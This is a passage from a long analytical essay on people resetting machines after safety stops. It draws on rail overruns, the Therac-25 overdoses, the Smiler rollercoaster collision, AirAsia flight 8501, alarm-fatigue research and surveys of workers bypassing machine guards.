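A human check can also make a machine more dangerous if designers use it to justify weaker automatic checks. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Uber disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking in self-driving mode to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the person behind the wheel to intervene (Fortune, 2018).

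Elish reports that the Volvo's braking system, which Uber had disabled, would have been expected to stop the car before it hit Herzberg. The operator had been looking down, and the first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, which Chiodo and colleagues describe as approximately human reaction time. The operator faced criminal charges, while Uber escaped criminal liability. Uber had a separate reason for disabling the system, so the case does not prove that the operator's presence caused the decision, but the decision would have been much harder to justify without an operator.

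Chiodo and colleagues describe a "two-way deferral of responsibility", in which the person relies too much on the machine and the designers rely too much on the person. The table shows what can happen in the warehouse if the designers let the share of problems caught by automatic checks fall from 50% to 25%.

| Problems caught automatically | When the person looks | Dangerous restarts prevented by the person | Dangerous restarts that still happen |
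|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No human reset required | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | Every stop | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | One stop in ten | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| 25% | Every stop | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| 25% | One stop in ten | 1.35 | 13.65 |

The person prevents more dangerous restarts when the automatic checks are weaker, because there are more to prevent. But if she looks only one time in ten, the warehouse has 13.65 dangerous restarts a month, compared with 10 if it had kept the better checks and required no human reset. Even a fall from 50% to 45% in the share of dangerous restarts that the checks prevent would cancel her contribution. If she always looked, she could make up for losing the automatic checks completely, and only 2 dangerous restarts a month would remain. Designers who expect full attention may therefore think they can safely weaken the checks, and discover their mistake only after an accident.

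Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. They follow incorrect advice, override good advice, and often trust a system more when its advice comes with an explanation, even if the advice is wrong. Green argues that requiring human oversight can therefore create false security, making a flawed system seem acceptable and shifting blame from those who chose it to those who operate it.

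One of his examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief and the technology companies blamed the human investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's evidence about human performance applies only partly to machine resets. Much of it comes from people judging an algorithm's predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and the algorithm may be more accurate than they are. Checking whether someone is standing behind a truck is far easier, and the worker can see places outside the scanner's range. Finding an intermittent fault in the scanner is closer to the tasks Green describes, because the equipment may contain the relevant information in a form the worker cannot interpret.

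His point about legitimacy is harder to answer with the formula, which assumes the machine is in use either way. Suppose a company would have rejected the truck as unsafe but accepts it because a person will clear every stop. If that person looks one time in ten, 9.1 dangerous restarts still happen each month, and none of them would have happened if the company had rejected the truck. Comparing the 9.1 with the 10 that would happen without a human reset makes the requirement look slightly beneficial, because the comparison leaves out the requirement's role in getting the truck accepted.

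Green proposes that public agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, with public review and approval before use. He does not recommend simply removing the person. For a reset requirement, his proposal would mean measuring q and d instead of assuming them. Records of unauthorised resets could provide some of the evidence.

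*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI in software development, suggests planting known faults and measuring how many reviewers catch. If a warehouse planted 50 harmless faults and its workers caught 5, it could estimate q × d at about 10%. It would still need to watch the workers or ask them to learn whether they missed the other 45 because they didn't look or because they looked and saw nothing wrong.

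## What happens when people reset without finding the cause?

Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies the emergency brake if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. The driver can then reset the equipment and drive on, but the rules require the driver to contact the signaller first and get authority to move, as the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) explains in *Signal passed at danger and subsequent near miss, Chalfont & Latimer station* (2021). The signaller's panel shows where the trains are, so the call gives the driver information that isn't available in the cab.

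### How often do drivers carry on?

By the end of 2014, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) had stopped 929 trains that had passed a red signal without authority and whose drivers had not braked. After 41 of these stops (4.4%), the driver reset the equipment and continued without permission, according to *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), by the railway industry's Train Protection Strategy Group.

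All 929 stops followed a real red signal, so the 4.4% measures how often drivers missed an actual danger. Including false stops would have mixed these cases with many harmless ones.

Drivers obeyed the rule after the other 888 stops, a far better record than that of the invented warehouse worker, who looks one time in ten. Following the rule is also easier than diagnosing the cause. A driver who wrongly believes the equipment has malfunctioned, but phones the signaller anyway, will learn about the red signal.

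The result may not carry over to machines that stop more often. From 2005 to 2014, TPWS stopped a train after a red signal roughly 73 times a year across the whole network. SICK's planning figure for a single warehouse truck is 370 resets a year. Most train drivers probably go years without such a stop, and the signaller's panel is likely to show when a driver breaks the rule.

Even so, the human step failed roughly eighty times as often as the equipment, though the figures for the two cover different periods and slightly different events. Between January 2002 and April 2013, trains passed red signals 1,770 times in places where TPWS should have braked them. The Train Protection Strategy Group counts one undetected equipment failure among these, a rate of 0.06%.

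The industry's risk model allowed for TPWS failing on 2% of the occasions when a train needed it. That 2% included equipment failures, other driver errors and a "nominal level" of reset and continue, but reset and continue alone had averaged 4.4%. The model assumed that the industry had since solved the problem. There was some reason to expect improvement, because a run of these events in the system's early years had prompted a review in 2004. The 4.4% is therefore an average over a period in which the rate changed.

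No later count made the same way appears to be public. The rail safety body RSSB reports in *Train operations* that the number of trains passing red signals rose over the three years to 2023/24. Drivers therefore have more chances to make this mistake, whatever share of them now make it.

### Two drivers who carried on

On 18 August 2006, a freight train with 18 empty wagons backed out of a yard into platform 4 at Purley, south of London. It stopped about 12 metres short of its signal, which the driver could not see from his seat. The colleague who had guided the train collected his things from the cab. The driver leaned out of the window to say goodbye, then sat down and saw a green signal.

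The green signal was for platform 5, where a passenger train was about to leave on a conflicting route. RAIB's *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007) reconstructs the next minute from the trains' data recorders. The freight driver passed his own red signal, and TPWS stopped his train 35 metres beyond it. He reset the system by removing and reinserting a key, without calling the signaller, and his train was moving again 52 seconds after passing the signal.

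The passenger train's driver had noticed the danger and stopped before leaving the platform. The freight train forced its way through a set of points (the movable rails at a junction) that the signaller had set for the passenger train. Its driver didn't notice the damage. The signaller saw on his panel that the freight train was still moving, but he had no direct radio link to the locomotive, so he turned a signal further along the line red. The freight driver stopped there, about 1.5 kilometres after the first red signal. He learned of his mistake only when he telephoned the signaller.

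The driver believed he had a green signal, and a second look would have seemed to confirm this because the light really was green. RAIB also thinks that temporarily overriding TPWS while leaving the yard probably confused him, and it found that he did not properly understand the system. A call before the reset would have corrected him, as the later call did.

At Chalfont & Latimer, north-west of London, the driver had a different explanation for his stop. On the evening of 21 June 2020, he was driving a Chiltern Railways passenger train on London Underground track, which has an older protection system. An arm beside each red signal strikes a lever on the train, called a tripcock, which applies the emergency brake. The TPWS count does not include this case, because the count covered a different system and had already ended.

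The driver passed two caution signals and then a red one at just under 60 miles per hour. RAIB concluded that he was probably fatigued. He had been awake for about 15 hours, and doctors later diagnosed sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing. The tripcock stopped the train 312 metres beyond the red signal and 530 metres before a junction.

The driver reset the safety stop about five seconds after the train stopped and drove off about four seconds later. The train ran through points set for another train and headed towards an occupied platform. When he felt a kick from the track, he applied the emergency brake and stopped about 23 metres from a stationary Underground train. Nobody was hurt.

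The driver told investigators he thought the tripcock had hit a heap of track ballast, an animal or some other object. This was a reasonable explanation on other parts of his route. Chiltern's trains also run on national lines whose signals have no arms to strike a tripcock, so every tripcock stop there is false. The company receives more than 100 reports of these stops a year, and an unknown number go unreported. RAIB thinks a lack of clarity about how to handle them may have influenced him.

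The signalling system had detected the overrun and turned the Underground train's signal red, but this information did not reach the Chiltern driver's cab. He could have learned it by calling the signaller, though he would have had to go through the Underground's control room because the two railways used different radios. He said he intended to report the stop at the next station, where the other train was standing.

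He had also restarted without authority after a TPWS stop in 2007 and after a stop by another protection system in 2015. He thought the 2015 stop had probably come from an equipment error that did not need reporting. Two earlier cases in an 18-year career are weak evidence of a personal habit. The signaller had dealt with 10 to 12 cases of Underground trains passing red signals, and none of those drivers had reset the tripcock and carried on without permission.

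### The Therac-25's proceed key

The Therac-25 could treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, using about 100 times the current needed for electron treatment, and passed the resulting X-rays through a filter. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software, as Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

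When the software detected an error, it could stop treatment in two ways. A "suspend" required a complete reset of the machine. A "pause", meant for less serious problems, required only the P key, for "proceed", which turned the beam back on with the same settings. One key press therefore served as both the reset and the restart. The operator could use it five times before the machine suspended treatment, according to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article.

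Pauses were common. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The messages were often just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. An operator involved in an overdose at another clinic testified that she had become insensitive to them. Her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was almost impossible.

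#### Hamilton

On 26 July 1985, a woman came to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, for her 24th treatment for cervical cancer. The machine shut down after five seconds, and the console showed an "H-tilt" error, "no dose" and a treatment pause. The operator pressed P, expecting the machine to deliver the prescribed dose this time, but it shut down again with the same display. The operator retried four times in all, and after the fifth pause the machine suspended treatment.

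A technician found nothing wrong with the machine, which was also familiar to the clinic's staff, and they treated six more patients that day. The woman had complained of a burning sensation in her hip. When she returned three days later with pain and swelling, the clinic took the machine out of service. She died of her cancer in November. According to the autopsy, she would have needed a total hip replacement because of the radiation if she had lived.

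The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), later estimated her dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical treatment. The estimate does not separate the first attempt from the four that followed, so it is unclear how much harm was added by pressing the P key.

The operator believed that the patient had received no dose because the display showed none, so reading the screen more carefully would not have helped. An independent measurement of the dose or a question to the patient after the first pause could have revealed the problem.

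Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make every dose-rate malfunction suspend treatment, which would have removed the option of pressing P. Leveson and Turner report that AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. A retry limit suits an oil burner, where the danger builds over several attempts. On the Therac-25, a single attempt could deliver a massive overdose, so a limit of three offered little protection.

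#### Tyler

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, was entering the settings for a man's ninth treatment. She typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up to correct it, and quickly pressed return through the remaining entries. The console showed that the beam was ready. She turned it on, and the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54".

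A sheet on the machine described the error as "dose input 2," which an AECL technician later testified meant that the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested, so it looked like an underdose, and the operator immediately pressed P.

In fact, her quick correction had triggered a software fault that left the turntable and the beam settings inconsistent. Simulations after the accident suggested the man could have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. A dose that high could overwhelm the chambers that measured the beam, and the software did not warn operators when this happened.

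The man felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the operator pressed P. He then felt an electric shock in his arm and pounded on the shielded door. The clinic's video monitor was unplugged and its intercom was broken. He died five months later from complications of the overdose.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error, and the clinic put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same typing correction for another patient, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom worked. She heard a loud noise and her patient moaning, and rushed into the room. Leveson and Turner do not describe a second press of the P key in this case.

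By the time the operator heard the second patient over the intercom, the first burst of radiation had already done the damage, and he died three weeks later. But what she heard and what he told her made it clear that the fault was more than a nuisance. The hospital's physicist took the machine out of service at once. The operator remembered what she had done, which was essential to finding the cause. She and the physicist repeated her keystrokes until they could produce the error at will, and found that it appeared only when she edited quickly.

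The same software fault existed in the Therac-20, where it only blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers. At a teaching centre in Chicago, these stops could happen three times a week when new students arrived, then not at all for months. They looked like a nuisance until the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, heard about the Tyler accidents, experimented with the students' odd editing sequences and traced the stops to the fault. Restarting without a diagnosis hurt nobody there because the machine's independent circuits stopped the dangerous beam every time.

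### The fifth train on the Smiler

The Smiler, a rollercoaster at the Alton Towers theme park in England, could run five trains at once. Its control system divided the track into sections called blocks and halted any train that was about to enter an occupied one. After such a "block stop", engineers could switch to maintenance mode and override the system.

Merlin Attractions Operations, the company that ran the park, pleaded guilty to a safety offence after a collision on 2 June 2015. The judge's sentencing remarks, Chambers (2016), in *Regina (HSE) v Merlin Attractions Operations Limited*, describe how it happened:

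1. Four trains were running when a fault occurred. Engineers took manual control, corrected it and used the opportunity to add a fifth train.
2. They sent an empty train round to check the track. It failed to clear the section between two lifts, probably because of a headwind, and they had to move it manually.
3. They sent a second empty train. It failed to complete a loop, again because of the wind, and rolled back into a dip in the track.
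4. Staff let a train with 16 passengers leave. The control system stopped it before it reached the block where the empty train was standing.
5. The engineers overrode the stop, and the passenger train ran into the empty one.

An expert compared the energy of the collision to that of a 1.5-ton family car travelling at 90 miles per hour. All 16 passengers were injured, and two young women needed partial leg amputations. The passengers hung at a 45-degree angle about 20 feet above the ground for four to five hours before rescuers freed them all.

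The control system had correctly detected a train in the next block. The engineers thought the stop was left over from the earlier fault, which they had fixed. They could account for four trains and did not realise there were now five, so they believed the empty train had returned and the track was clear. Cameras covered most of the track, and the control room screens would have shown them the stationary train.

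A written count of the trains could also have corrected them, especially after a second team of engineers joined the first. Chambers criticised the lack of communication and double-checking, and said that a written procedure and a single supervisor could easily have prevented the accident. He considered the company fundamentally at fault and the engineers to have been doing their best in a flawed system, and he rejected the company's early suggestion that human error was the cause. He fined the company £5 million.

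### A rudder fault on AirAsia flight 8501

The last case involves a fault that people kept resetting, but no safety stop, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air when a part fails. Instead, the crew receives a warning and a procedure to follow. On 28 December 2014, an Indonesia AirAsia Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore crashed into the sea, killing all 162 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reported its findings in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015).

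The fault was in the rudder travel limiter, which restricts the rudder's movement at high speed to protect the aircraft's structure. Investigators found solder cracks in both channels of the limiter's electronics, and these cracks could interrupt the electrical connection. Two flight augmentation computers control the limiter and also help stabilise the aircraft.

The airline's maintenance records listed 23 problems with the limiter in 2014. Maintenance staff usually reset the computers, with their push-buttons or by pulling and reinserting circuit breakers, then ran a test and closed the case when the aircraft passed. A test just after a reset could easily miss a connection that failed only now and then. The troubleshooting manual called for a new electronic module if the problem persisted, but staff treated each recurrence as a new defect.

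The airline's definition of a repetitive defect made the pattern harder to see. A defect counted as repetitive only if three attempts at repair had failed and it had recurred within seven flights or three days. Because the airline treated a passed test as a successful repair, the limiter problems never met this definition. The airline also relied mainly on problems that pilots wrote in the logbook. On 23 December, the aircraft's automatic report recorded four limiter problems, but pilots wrote none in the logbook.

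The captain of flight 8501 had experienced the fault three days before the crash, while preparing for another flight. An engineer came to the cockpit and reset the circuit breakers. The captain asked whether he could do the same if the problem returned, and the engineer replied that he could reset them whenever the instruction appeared on the aircraft's warning display. The fault returned on the ground, and another breaker reset failed to clear it. Engineers then replaced one of the two computers. A workshop later found nothing wrong with the computer they had removed.

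On 28 December, the limiter failed four times in less than 15 minutes. After each of the first three failures, the pilots followed the procedure on the display, switching the computers off and on again one at a time with their push-buttons. Each reset got the limiter working again, but it failed again after about eight minutes, then four, then two.

After the fourth failure, the flight recorder showed a different pattern, similar to the one from the breaker resets on 25 December. KNKT concluded that someone had probably reset the breakers in flight. Both computers lost power in turn, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls switched to a mode without several of their normal protections. The rudder moved two degrees to the left, and the aircraft rolled. Neither pilot responded until nine seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft had reached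 54 degrees of roll.

The first officer pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed steeply and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain gave the contradictory command to "pull down", and the two pilots moved their controls in opposite directions. The recording ended less than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The breaker reset probably began this sequence, but the aircraft was still flyable, and the crash also depended on how the pilots handled it. Both computers had regained power within seconds, but their functions stayed unavailable because nobody pressed the push-buttons off and on again.

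The aircraft's warning system showed the pilots that the limiter was faulty, but not why. KNKT thinks the captain may have adopted the engineer's method after watching it used. If so, he had seen that the breakers could be reset on the ground, but not what would happen if they were reset in flight with the autopilot on.

Clearer wording in the handbook could have corrected him. The handbook generally limited in-flight resets to a list of computers, but the next sentence told crews to understand the consequences before acting on others. KNKT found this ambiguous. If the pilots had left the fault alone, the rudder's limit would have stayed locked at its existing setting, which was probably tolerable in level flight. But the warnings kept returning, and the crew had no approved way to reduce the distraction.

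### Habit and mistaken diagnosis

People can press the reset button out of habit or because they have misunderstood the situation. One way to tell which is to ask whether the same person would still have pressed it if they had never experienced a false stop.

The engineers on the Smiler probably would have made their mistake even without earlier false stops. They had repaired a fault, sent out two empty trains and found an explanation for the new stop, but they had miscounted the trains. Habit may have made them more willing to accept that explanation. Merlin argued that block resets were rare, but it supplied no full history of them, and the prosecution's expert doubted the claim. The freight driver's mistake at Purley also seems not to have depended on earlier false stops, since he was looking at a green signal.

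The Tyler operator is the clearest example of habit. She pressed P at once because that was the normal response to a pause. Someone who had never seen a malfunction might have called for help. But if she had stopped to study the display, she would have found an apparent underdose and a code that nobody at the clinic could explain, so stopping would have helped only if she had also checked on the patient.

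At Chalfont & Latimer, the driver settled on an explanation in only five seconds, and many earlier false stops on other lines made it plausible. In the AirAsia case, the habit was mainly in the maintenance organisation, where staff repeated a reset and a test for a year. The captain had at least asked an engineer what he was allowed to do.

Removing false stops makes habitual clearing less likely, but it would not have helped the Smiler's engineers notice their fifth train. They needed a reliable count of the trains or a look at the cameras. At Purley, the driver needed to speak to someone who could see which signal applied to him.

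These cases cannot show how often a reset requirement prevents harm, because investigators mostly study the occasions when something went wrong. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident, and AirAsia's staff had cleared the limiter fault many times without injuring anyone. When a person refuses to restart a machine and finds a real fault, there may be no accident report. The railway figures avoid part of this problem because they include the 888 stops after which drivers followed the rule. They show how often drivers obeyed, but not how many accidents this prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if those drivers had carried on.

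## Why do operators come to clear faults by habit?

Operators clear faults by habit mainly because most stops turn out to be harmless and inspecting each one takes time that employers rarely reward. Psychologists have studied responses to harmless warnings for more than fifty years, mostly in experiments with alarms.

### When warnings keep proving false

People and animals respond less and less to a signal that repeats without consequences. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm calls* reports an experiment in which Australian magpies heard eight alarm calls in a row. With no snake in sight, the birds spent 59.4% of their time on the lookout after the first call and 9.1% after the eighth. With a snake present, the share fell only from 71.6% to 56.1%, a drop that could have been chance. Both groups heard eight calls, so repetition alone cannot explain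 the loss of vigilance.

People can also stop believing a warning (the "cry wolf" effect). The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with something painful, cancelled the threat, and then announced a similar one. They reacted with less fear the second time. Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, called this the false alarm effect and then studied it in people who could protect themselves or had another task to do.

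LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect by asking participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. The experiment had 354 participants and found a significant but moderate cry wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

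Evidence from real emergencies is mixed. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings become less effective over time at getting people to act early when a hazard has many false alarms, but some field studies have found no clear effect. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes several false dam alarms in Carnation, Washington. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else came. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

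A machine with a latched stop is already standing still, so an operator who doubts the stop can take five minutes to check without adding to the danger, whereas waiting below a failing dam could be fatal. Distrust of the stop becomes harmful only when the operator resets the machine without checking.

Operators may distrust alarms even when the sensors are better. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that even very sensitive detectors often give mostly false warnings, because the dangers they look for are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe situations. If 1 situation in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 1 alarm in 11 is genuine. In their experiments, people responded more slowly when fewer of the warnings were true, much as nurses do on wards with many false alarms.

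### Matching the response to the alarm's record

People rarely go straight from answering every alarm to answering none. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students a task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% answered all or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had modest effects on the responses. The findings later appeared in Bliss, Gilson and Deaton's journal article *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995).

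Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms works badly, though it feels like a fair compromise. If 25% of alarms are true and an operator answers 25% of all alarms at random, she misses three quarters of the true ones. She also makes the right choice only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% if she ignored every alarm. If missing a true alarm has serious consequences, she should answer every alarm.

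In the warehouse example, 20 of the 1,000 stops each month are genuine. A worker who matched that rate would inspect 2% of stops, or 20 a month. She could sincerely say that she sometimes checks, but she would prevent an average of 0.18 dangerous restarts a month, compared with 9 if she inspected every stop.

In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Schuler (2024) found that people complied blindly with alarms less often when a smaller share of the alarms was true, and cross-checked more often when the automation performed worse. False alarms can therefore lead people to check more, at least if checking is quick and they know how to do it.

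Schuler also ran an experiment with 125 participants, who kept up a tracking task while looking for threats in images with the help of an imperfect detector. Their behaviour moved towards the best strategy Schuler had calculated, because they learned from feedback after each decision. In related experiments, participants gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to focus more on the tracking task. Factory workers also have other tasks, but they seldom get such prompt feedback on a reset.

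### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

A warning system also influences people while it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer therefore distinguishes compliance, which means acting when a warning appears, from reliance, which means assuming all is well when no warning appears. His example is a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot complies with the warning by responding to it, and relies on it by not looking for ice while it is off.

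False alarms give people reason to comply less with alarms, and missed dangers give them reason to rely less on the system's silence. Schuler's meta-analysis supports this separation, since blind compliance rose with the share of alarms that were true (regression coefficient 0.74) and blind reliance rose with the share of silences that were correct (0.89). Participants in Schuler's own experiment also adapted to the two kinds of error independently.

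This helps to explain why the worker in the aisle may dismiss the scanner's latest stop as she presses reset, yet still trust the scanner to stop the truck if someone steps out. After many false stops, she may think it is too sensitive, but it has always stopped for people before. This combination is dangerous if the scanner is crooked, because the stop was genuine and the scanner may now fail to stop the truck when a person steps out.

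### Can an unreliable aid be worse than none?

In 2007, the human-factors researchers Wickens and Dixon reviewed experiments in which people worked with imperfect automated aids. They estimated that people performed worse with an aid that was less than about 70% reliable than with no aid at all.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, retested this estimate for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts aircraft conflicts was accurate enough for wider use by air traffic controllers. They estimated the break-even point at 65% from 12 studies, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%, so the data do not support a precise threshold.

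Reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including the times it correctly stays silent. The detector in the earlier example is 99% reliable by this definition, although 10 of its 11 alarms are false. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with the aircraft tool. Its reliability was above the confidence interval if they counted all its correct silences, and below it if they counted none. They found no dependable link between people's performance and the share of alerts that were true. Knowing what share of a machine's stops are genuine is therefore not enough to apply the 70% figure to it.

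Later experiments also cast doubt on a fixed threshold. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes two laboratory experiments on spotting road hazards. When the only errors were badly timed warnings, an early warning that was 80% reliable helped people find the hazard about 400 milliseconds sooner. When the errors included false alarms, the warnings did not help at any reliability tested. Hazards also appeared at different rates in the two experiments, so false alarms may not fully explain the difference in results.

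People sometimes rely on an aid more or less than its reliability warrants. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), they may keep depending on an aid after its reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found the opposite error. The aid tested there was accurate enough to be right about 93% of the time under neutral conditions, and it indicated how certain its judgments were. Participants still used it poorly, working with it much less efficiently than pairs of people work with each other.

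All these experiments compare people who receive advice with people who don't. A safety stop also brakes the truck, whether or not anyone believes the signal. A scanner that causes many false stops can still prevent many collisions, so Wickens and Dixon's estimate does not justify removing it. The estimate is more relevant to what happens after the stop, when the operator decides how much attention the signal deserves.

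### Why skipping the inspection can be reasonable

Suppose an operator has dealt with 200 stops and all of them were harmless. She can estimate the chance that the next one is genuine with a simple rule from Bayesian statistics:

Chance that the next stop is genuine = (g + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of stops so far and g is the number that were genuine. The rule assumes a uniform prior, meaning that before the first stop she considered every share of genuine stops, from none to all, equally likely. With n = 200 and g = 0, the chance that the next stop is genuine is 1 in 202, or about 0.5%.

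If an inspection takes 5 minutes and always finds the fault, the operator must spend an average of 1,010 minutes on inspections to find one genuine stop. The inspections are therefore worthwhile only if finding it prevents harm that outweighs about 17 hours of her time. Many faults would do less harm than that, because the truck might stop again at the next corner or a colleague might notice the problem later in the day.

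An injury would cost far more, but clearing a genuine stop without checking usually does not lead to one. Suppose it does 1 time in 100. The table compares an operator who makes 370 resets a year, SICK's assumption for one truck, with a company that runs 100 such trucks. Neither checks any stops.

| | One operator | Company with 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Resets per year | 370 | 37,000 |
| Genuine stops per year | 1.8 | 183 |
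| Injuries | One in about 55 years | Nearly two a year |
| Time needed to inspect every stop | 31 hours a year | About 3,080 hours a year |

The operator will probably retire without causing an injury, and her experience will seem to confirm that inspections are a waste of time. But the company can expect an injury every six or seven months. Inspecting every stop would take about 1,700 hours for each injury avoided, roughly one person's working year. The inspections are worthwhile if an injury costs the company and the victim more than that labor costs.

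The odds of an injury per stop are the same for the operator and the company. But checking the machine takes the operator's own time and risks making her miss her production target, while any injury will probably happen to somebody else. The company pays for the inspections and at least part of the cost of an injury, and it has enough machines to expect rare losses as a regular expense. It should therefore require more checking than an operator would choose.

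A company can also estimate the risk better than one operator can. After 200 harmless stops, the true share of genuine stops could still be as high as 1 in 68 (the upper end of a 95% range under the same uniform prior). At that rate, inspecting every stop would be worthwhile if catching a genuine one avoided harm equivalent to about 340 minutes. One operator needs years to narrow the range much further, but a company could do so within weeks by inspecting stops across its fleet and pooling the results.

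The estimate also assumes that past and future stops are of the same kind. The harmless tripcock stops on national lines, for example, provided almost no evidence about the one at Chalfont & Latimer. Similarly, 200 obstacle stops in a busy aisle are poor evidence about the first stop after a collision.

### What the workplace adds

The operator can count a stop as harmless only if she would have found out if it were genuine. In the laboratory, participants often learn within seconds whether they were right. But when the operator releases a truck with a crooked scanner, she sees it drive away normally and remembers the stop as harmless. If the truck hits someone on the next shift, she may never hear that the two events were connected. Her estimate of 1 in 202 may therefore be too low, and each stop she fails to investigate makes her more confident in it.

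Cryptic fault codes make faults harder to check. If a display shows only a number, the operator has to find the manual or call a technician to learn what to look for, and the manual may not explain the code, as happened with the Therac-25.

Pressure to produce makes a five-minute inspection harder to justify, especially when the stopped machine holds up others. Praise can also encourage quick resets. A supervisor who thanks a worker for getting the line moving in ten seconds rewards the reset without knowing whether the worker checked anything. An inspection that finds nothing shows up in the production figures as lost time.

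#### Evidence from bypassed guards

Surveys of machine guards show that these pressures can strongly affect behaviour. Bypassing a guard, for example by bridging its switch, usually takes more planning than pressing reset, but in both cases the operator gives up protection to save time.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed German metalworking firms for the country's accident insurers (*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, 2006). In 940 questionnaires, mostly from inspectors and safety specialists, respondents estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of protective devices. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth break this estimate down into 14% bypassed permanently and 23% temporarily (*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, 2006). Of the reasons respondents gave, 43% concerned time: faster work, pressure to perform or higher output.

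Apfeld and colleagues also examined 202 actual cases. Bypassing the device took an average of only 12 minutes. Firms tolerated it in almost 60% of cases and expected it of their operators in about 14%. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors and safety specialists rated the resulting danger at 4.23, while operators rated it at 2.53.

That difference could mean the operators knew their machines better, but the machines in the sample had already had 27 accidents and 13 near misses, though not all of these were due to the bypass. Apfeld and colleagues think operators underestimate the danger because experience gradually turns "nothing has happened 1,000 times" into "nothing ever happens". Only 3% of operators said they enjoyed the risk as a challenge, and more than 80% did not feel unsafe.

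DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, ran a similar survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022. Its *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that 27.2% of machines had bypassed safeguards, including 10% where the bypass was permanent. The lower figure may not be an improvement on the earlier 37%, because the earlier survey counted protective devices in metalworking and the later one counted machines in many industries. In woodworking and metalworking alone, the later figure was 39.6%. Both surveys rely on estimates, and the later one recruited people through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond.

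In the later survey, respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults as the most common occasion for bypassing a safeguard (63.3%). About half (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the bypass.

Respondents at workplaces where superiors tolerated bypassing estimated that 33% of machines were bypassed, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. They were also more likely to report past accidents from bypassing (36.8% compared with 17.9%). Tolerance may encourage workers to bypass guards, but company size could explain part of the difference, because small firms had both more bypassed machines and more tolerant managers. DGUV does not separate the two influences.

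Some workers had little choice but to bypass a guard. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, explains that many machines offer no safe way to set them up or troubleshoot them. Apfeld and colleagues found this problem in about 30 to 40% of the machines they examined where workers had bypassed guards for automatic operation or setting up. A worker who can find a fault only by watching a moving part with the guard open must either bypass the guard or leave the fault unexplained.

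### Habit, shortcut or wrong diagnosis?

An operator may wrongly reset a machine out of habit, because she has misdiagnosed the fault, or because she knows she should check and decides not to. Each cause needs a different remedy. The button press looks the same in all three cases, so an investigator has to ask the operator, preferably soon after the reset, why she thinks the machine stopped.

| Kind of wrongful reset | Likely answer to "Why did it stop?" | Example | What is likely to help |
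|---|---|---|---|
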